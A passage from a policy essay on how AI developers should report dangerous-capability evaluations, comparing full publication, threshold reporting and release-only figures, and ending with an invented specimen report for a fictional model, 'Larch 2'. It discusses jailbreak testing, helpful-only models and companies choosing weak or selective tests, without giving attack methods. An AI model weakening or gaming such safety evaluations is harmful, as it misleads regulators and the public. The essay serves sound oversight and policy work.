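### Three positions on disclosure

Under full publication, a company reports both figures to everyone. McCaslin and colleagues give the best general reason for openness. They argue that detailed reports let others find errors and repeat tests, and help governments avoid too much or too little caution. With both figures, readers can also see whether a release depends on the model's limited abilities or on its mitigations.

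Under threshold reporting, the company tells the public only whether a model crossed a threshold. It sends the scores and methods to a government body, which can write a public summary. The main advantage is that officials with the right expertise can examine dangerous details without making them available to attackers. Bowen and colleagues want disclosure of both the pre- and post-mitigation figures to approved government bodies to be mandatory. They prefer that the public also see raw scores but would accept threshold reporting as a minimum, which is less public disclosure than the title of their paper suggests.

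The narrowest option is to publish only the figure for the released system. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 came close to this, although Bowen and colleagues record no argument from Google for doing so. The best argument is that customers and most attackers will have access only to the released system. A pre-mitigation score describes a product nobody can buy, and newspapers may report it as if it applied to the released system. A company that doesn't need the score also doesn't need to build a helpful-only model, which could be stolen.

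That argument is reasonable when people use the model through a chat window, but not when its weights are released or stolen. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, readers also need to know how much harm the model could now help with, which the post-mitigation figure doesn't measure.

### Information hazards and trade secrets

A single score gives an attacker little practical help. Knowing that a model correctly answered 62% of a set of biology questions doesn't reveal any of the answers. The score may draw attention to a model worth attacking or stealing, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. But companies already advertise their models' scientific and programming skills, and outsiders can estimate dangerous knowledge from mild multiple-choice questions that the released model will answer. Keeping the pre-mitigation score secret would therefore hide less than it seems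 to.

Post-mitigation results can be more sensitive. A table of compliance rates by subject and type of attack would show an attacker where to start. A company can reduce this danger by grouping subjects together and publishing a result only after fixing the weakness it reveals. FAR.AI publishes what it costs to break named systems, which gives buyers and regulators a reason to press for improvements, but publishing the attack itself would not necessarily be wise.

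Sample questions, good answers and working jailbreaks are the most dangerous details to publish. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company leave the dangerous details out of the report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement. For sample questions, they suggest printing a redacted example, which still shows readers how difficult the task is and how much detail it demands.

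The same approach works for trade secrets. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold elicitation methods because they are commercially valuable. This is plausible, since methods that raise a score on a test of dangerous capabilities can also improve an ordinary product. Publishing the total staff hours and a list of the tools would reveal much less than describing the methods. Companies have a weaker commercial reason to hide the scores themselves, particularly if they publish capability benchmarks whenever they launch a model.

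These objections justify withholding methods from the public, at least for a time, but rarely the two summary figures. An exception might be a test so narrow that its score reveals whether one particular attack is possible. In that case a company could publish whether the score crossed a threshold and let a government body confirm it.

### Comparability between companies

Threshold reporting is hardest to compare because each company sets its own thresholds. "Below the threshold" could mean a score of 20% at one company and 59% at another. Even two models from the same company can get the same public result when one is much closer to being dangerous, so readers miss the early warning a rising score would give.

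Raw scores are only a partial solution, because results also depend on how a test is run. The virology result for o3 changed substantially with the answer format, and companies give their models different tools and numbers of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty about how well protective measures work to a shortage of shared metrics. For useful comparisons, companies would need to run at least one test in a common format in addition to any they design themselves.

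Outsiders can do part of this for released systems. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a minimal standard that developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a fixed set of easily available jailbreaks. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several leading models don't meet it. Because every system faces the same attacks, the results are easier to compare than the companies' own refusal rates. But FAR.AI deliberately set a low standard, so passing doesn't show that a system can resist an expert. Testing against it also can't produce a pre-mitigation figure for a closed model.

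Systems from companies that publish only the figure for the released system could be compared in this way without the companies reporting anything themselves. Readers would then know which system is easier to misuse today, but not how the systems rank without their mitigations.

### The incentive to measure less

A company that must publish its test results may choose a weak test, or none, if a strong one might produce alarming headlines. This is a serious objection to full publication, but threshold reporting has the same problem, since weak elicitation can keep a model below the threshold. A rule that covered only the released system would make the problem worse, because public reporting would no longer give companies a reason to run pre-mitigation tests.

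Companies can also run many tests and publish only the reassuring results. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of staying below the danger level on any one test, independently of the others. After five tests, the company would have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of having at least one reassuring result to publish, even though the model would exceed the danger level 60% of the time.

Lawmakers can weaken both incentives by tying the duty to a model's release instead of its test results. The company would have to run specified tests before release and report all of them, including any it stopped early. The EU Code comes close, since it requires state-of-the-art evaluations and all the relevant results, though only in the report to the AI Office. STREAM achieves less because it is voluntary, but a company that follows it has to tell readers if it didn't test other levels of safeguards.

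A reporting duty also needs some outside checking. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, so the figures it reported were wrong. If an outside institute repeats even a sample of a developer's tests, the developer has a reason not to choose weak elicitation, because the institute might get a much higher score.

Together, the objections favour publishing both summary figures and sending the sensitive methods to an independent body. This provides more information than threshold reporting at little extra risk, and it covers the cases that a figure for the released system leaves out. It depends on a competent body with enough staff and access to test unmitigated models. Where there is none, publishing both figures would still be useful, but readers would have to take the developer's word for how hard it had tested the models.

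### A specimen report

A short report can let readers check a release claim. The example below is for Larch 2, an invented model whose developer wants to offer it through a chat window and an API. It covers only biological misuse, and a developer would add a similar page for every other serious risk. The confidence intervals use Wilson's method.

| Entry | Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| Release claim | Novices with basic biology training can't get enough help through chat or the API to make a biological weapon. The claim doesn't cover fine-tuning, open weights or theft. |
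| Versions tested | Before mitigations: a helpful-only version of the release model, within one percentage point of it on general science. After mitigations: the release model and all its filters. |
| Mitigations removed | Refusal training, input and output classifiers, account bans. Filtering of the training data remained. |
| Pre-mitigation figure | 124 of 200 questions correct, or 62% (95% interval 55–68%). The developer set the threshold at 50% before the test. |
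| Refusals in that test | 4 of 200, all counted as wrong |
| Elicitation | 300 staff hours, with web search and laboratory reference tools |
| Post-mitigation figure | 24 of 300 dangerous requests answered under attack, or 8% (interval 5–12%), including 2 of the 60 most serious |
| Attack effort | 10 specialists for 40 hours each, exempt from account bans. They found no universal jailbreak. |
| Outside check | A government institute had access to both versions, repeated the capability test and scored 65%. It saw the full methods and confirmed that this summary is accurate. |
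| Grounds for withdrawing the claim | A universal jailbreak that the developer can't block within seven days, or any new form of access |

Even the lower end of the capability result's interval, 55%, is above the 50% threshold, so the developer can't argue that the model is harmless. The four refusals hardly matter, because counting them as correct would raise the score only to 64%. The institute's 65% is within sampling error. The release therefore depends on the mitigations, and the developer has rightly excluded open weights from the claim.

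The mitigations look strong against a novice. Specialists spent 400 hours attacking the system, with no risk of losing their accounts, and got answers to 8% of the requests. The evidence is weaker for the most serious group of requests. The system answered two of only 60, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%. If one such answer were enough to make a weapon, the evidence wouldn't support the claim, and the developer should test many more of these requests before release.

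Each entry prevents a particular mistake. Without a list of the mitigations that were removed, a reader might assume that the pre-mitigation figure reflects knowledge the developer had filtered out of the training data. Without the attack effort, a reader couldn't tell whether the 8% came from only an afternoon's work. If the developer left out the threshold or set it after seeing the scores, it could call 62% acceptable.

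The specimen omits the false refusal rate because the safety claim doesn't depend on it, although customers would want to know it. If a model scored 15% before mitigations with equally strong elicitation, the developer could also omit the attack results.
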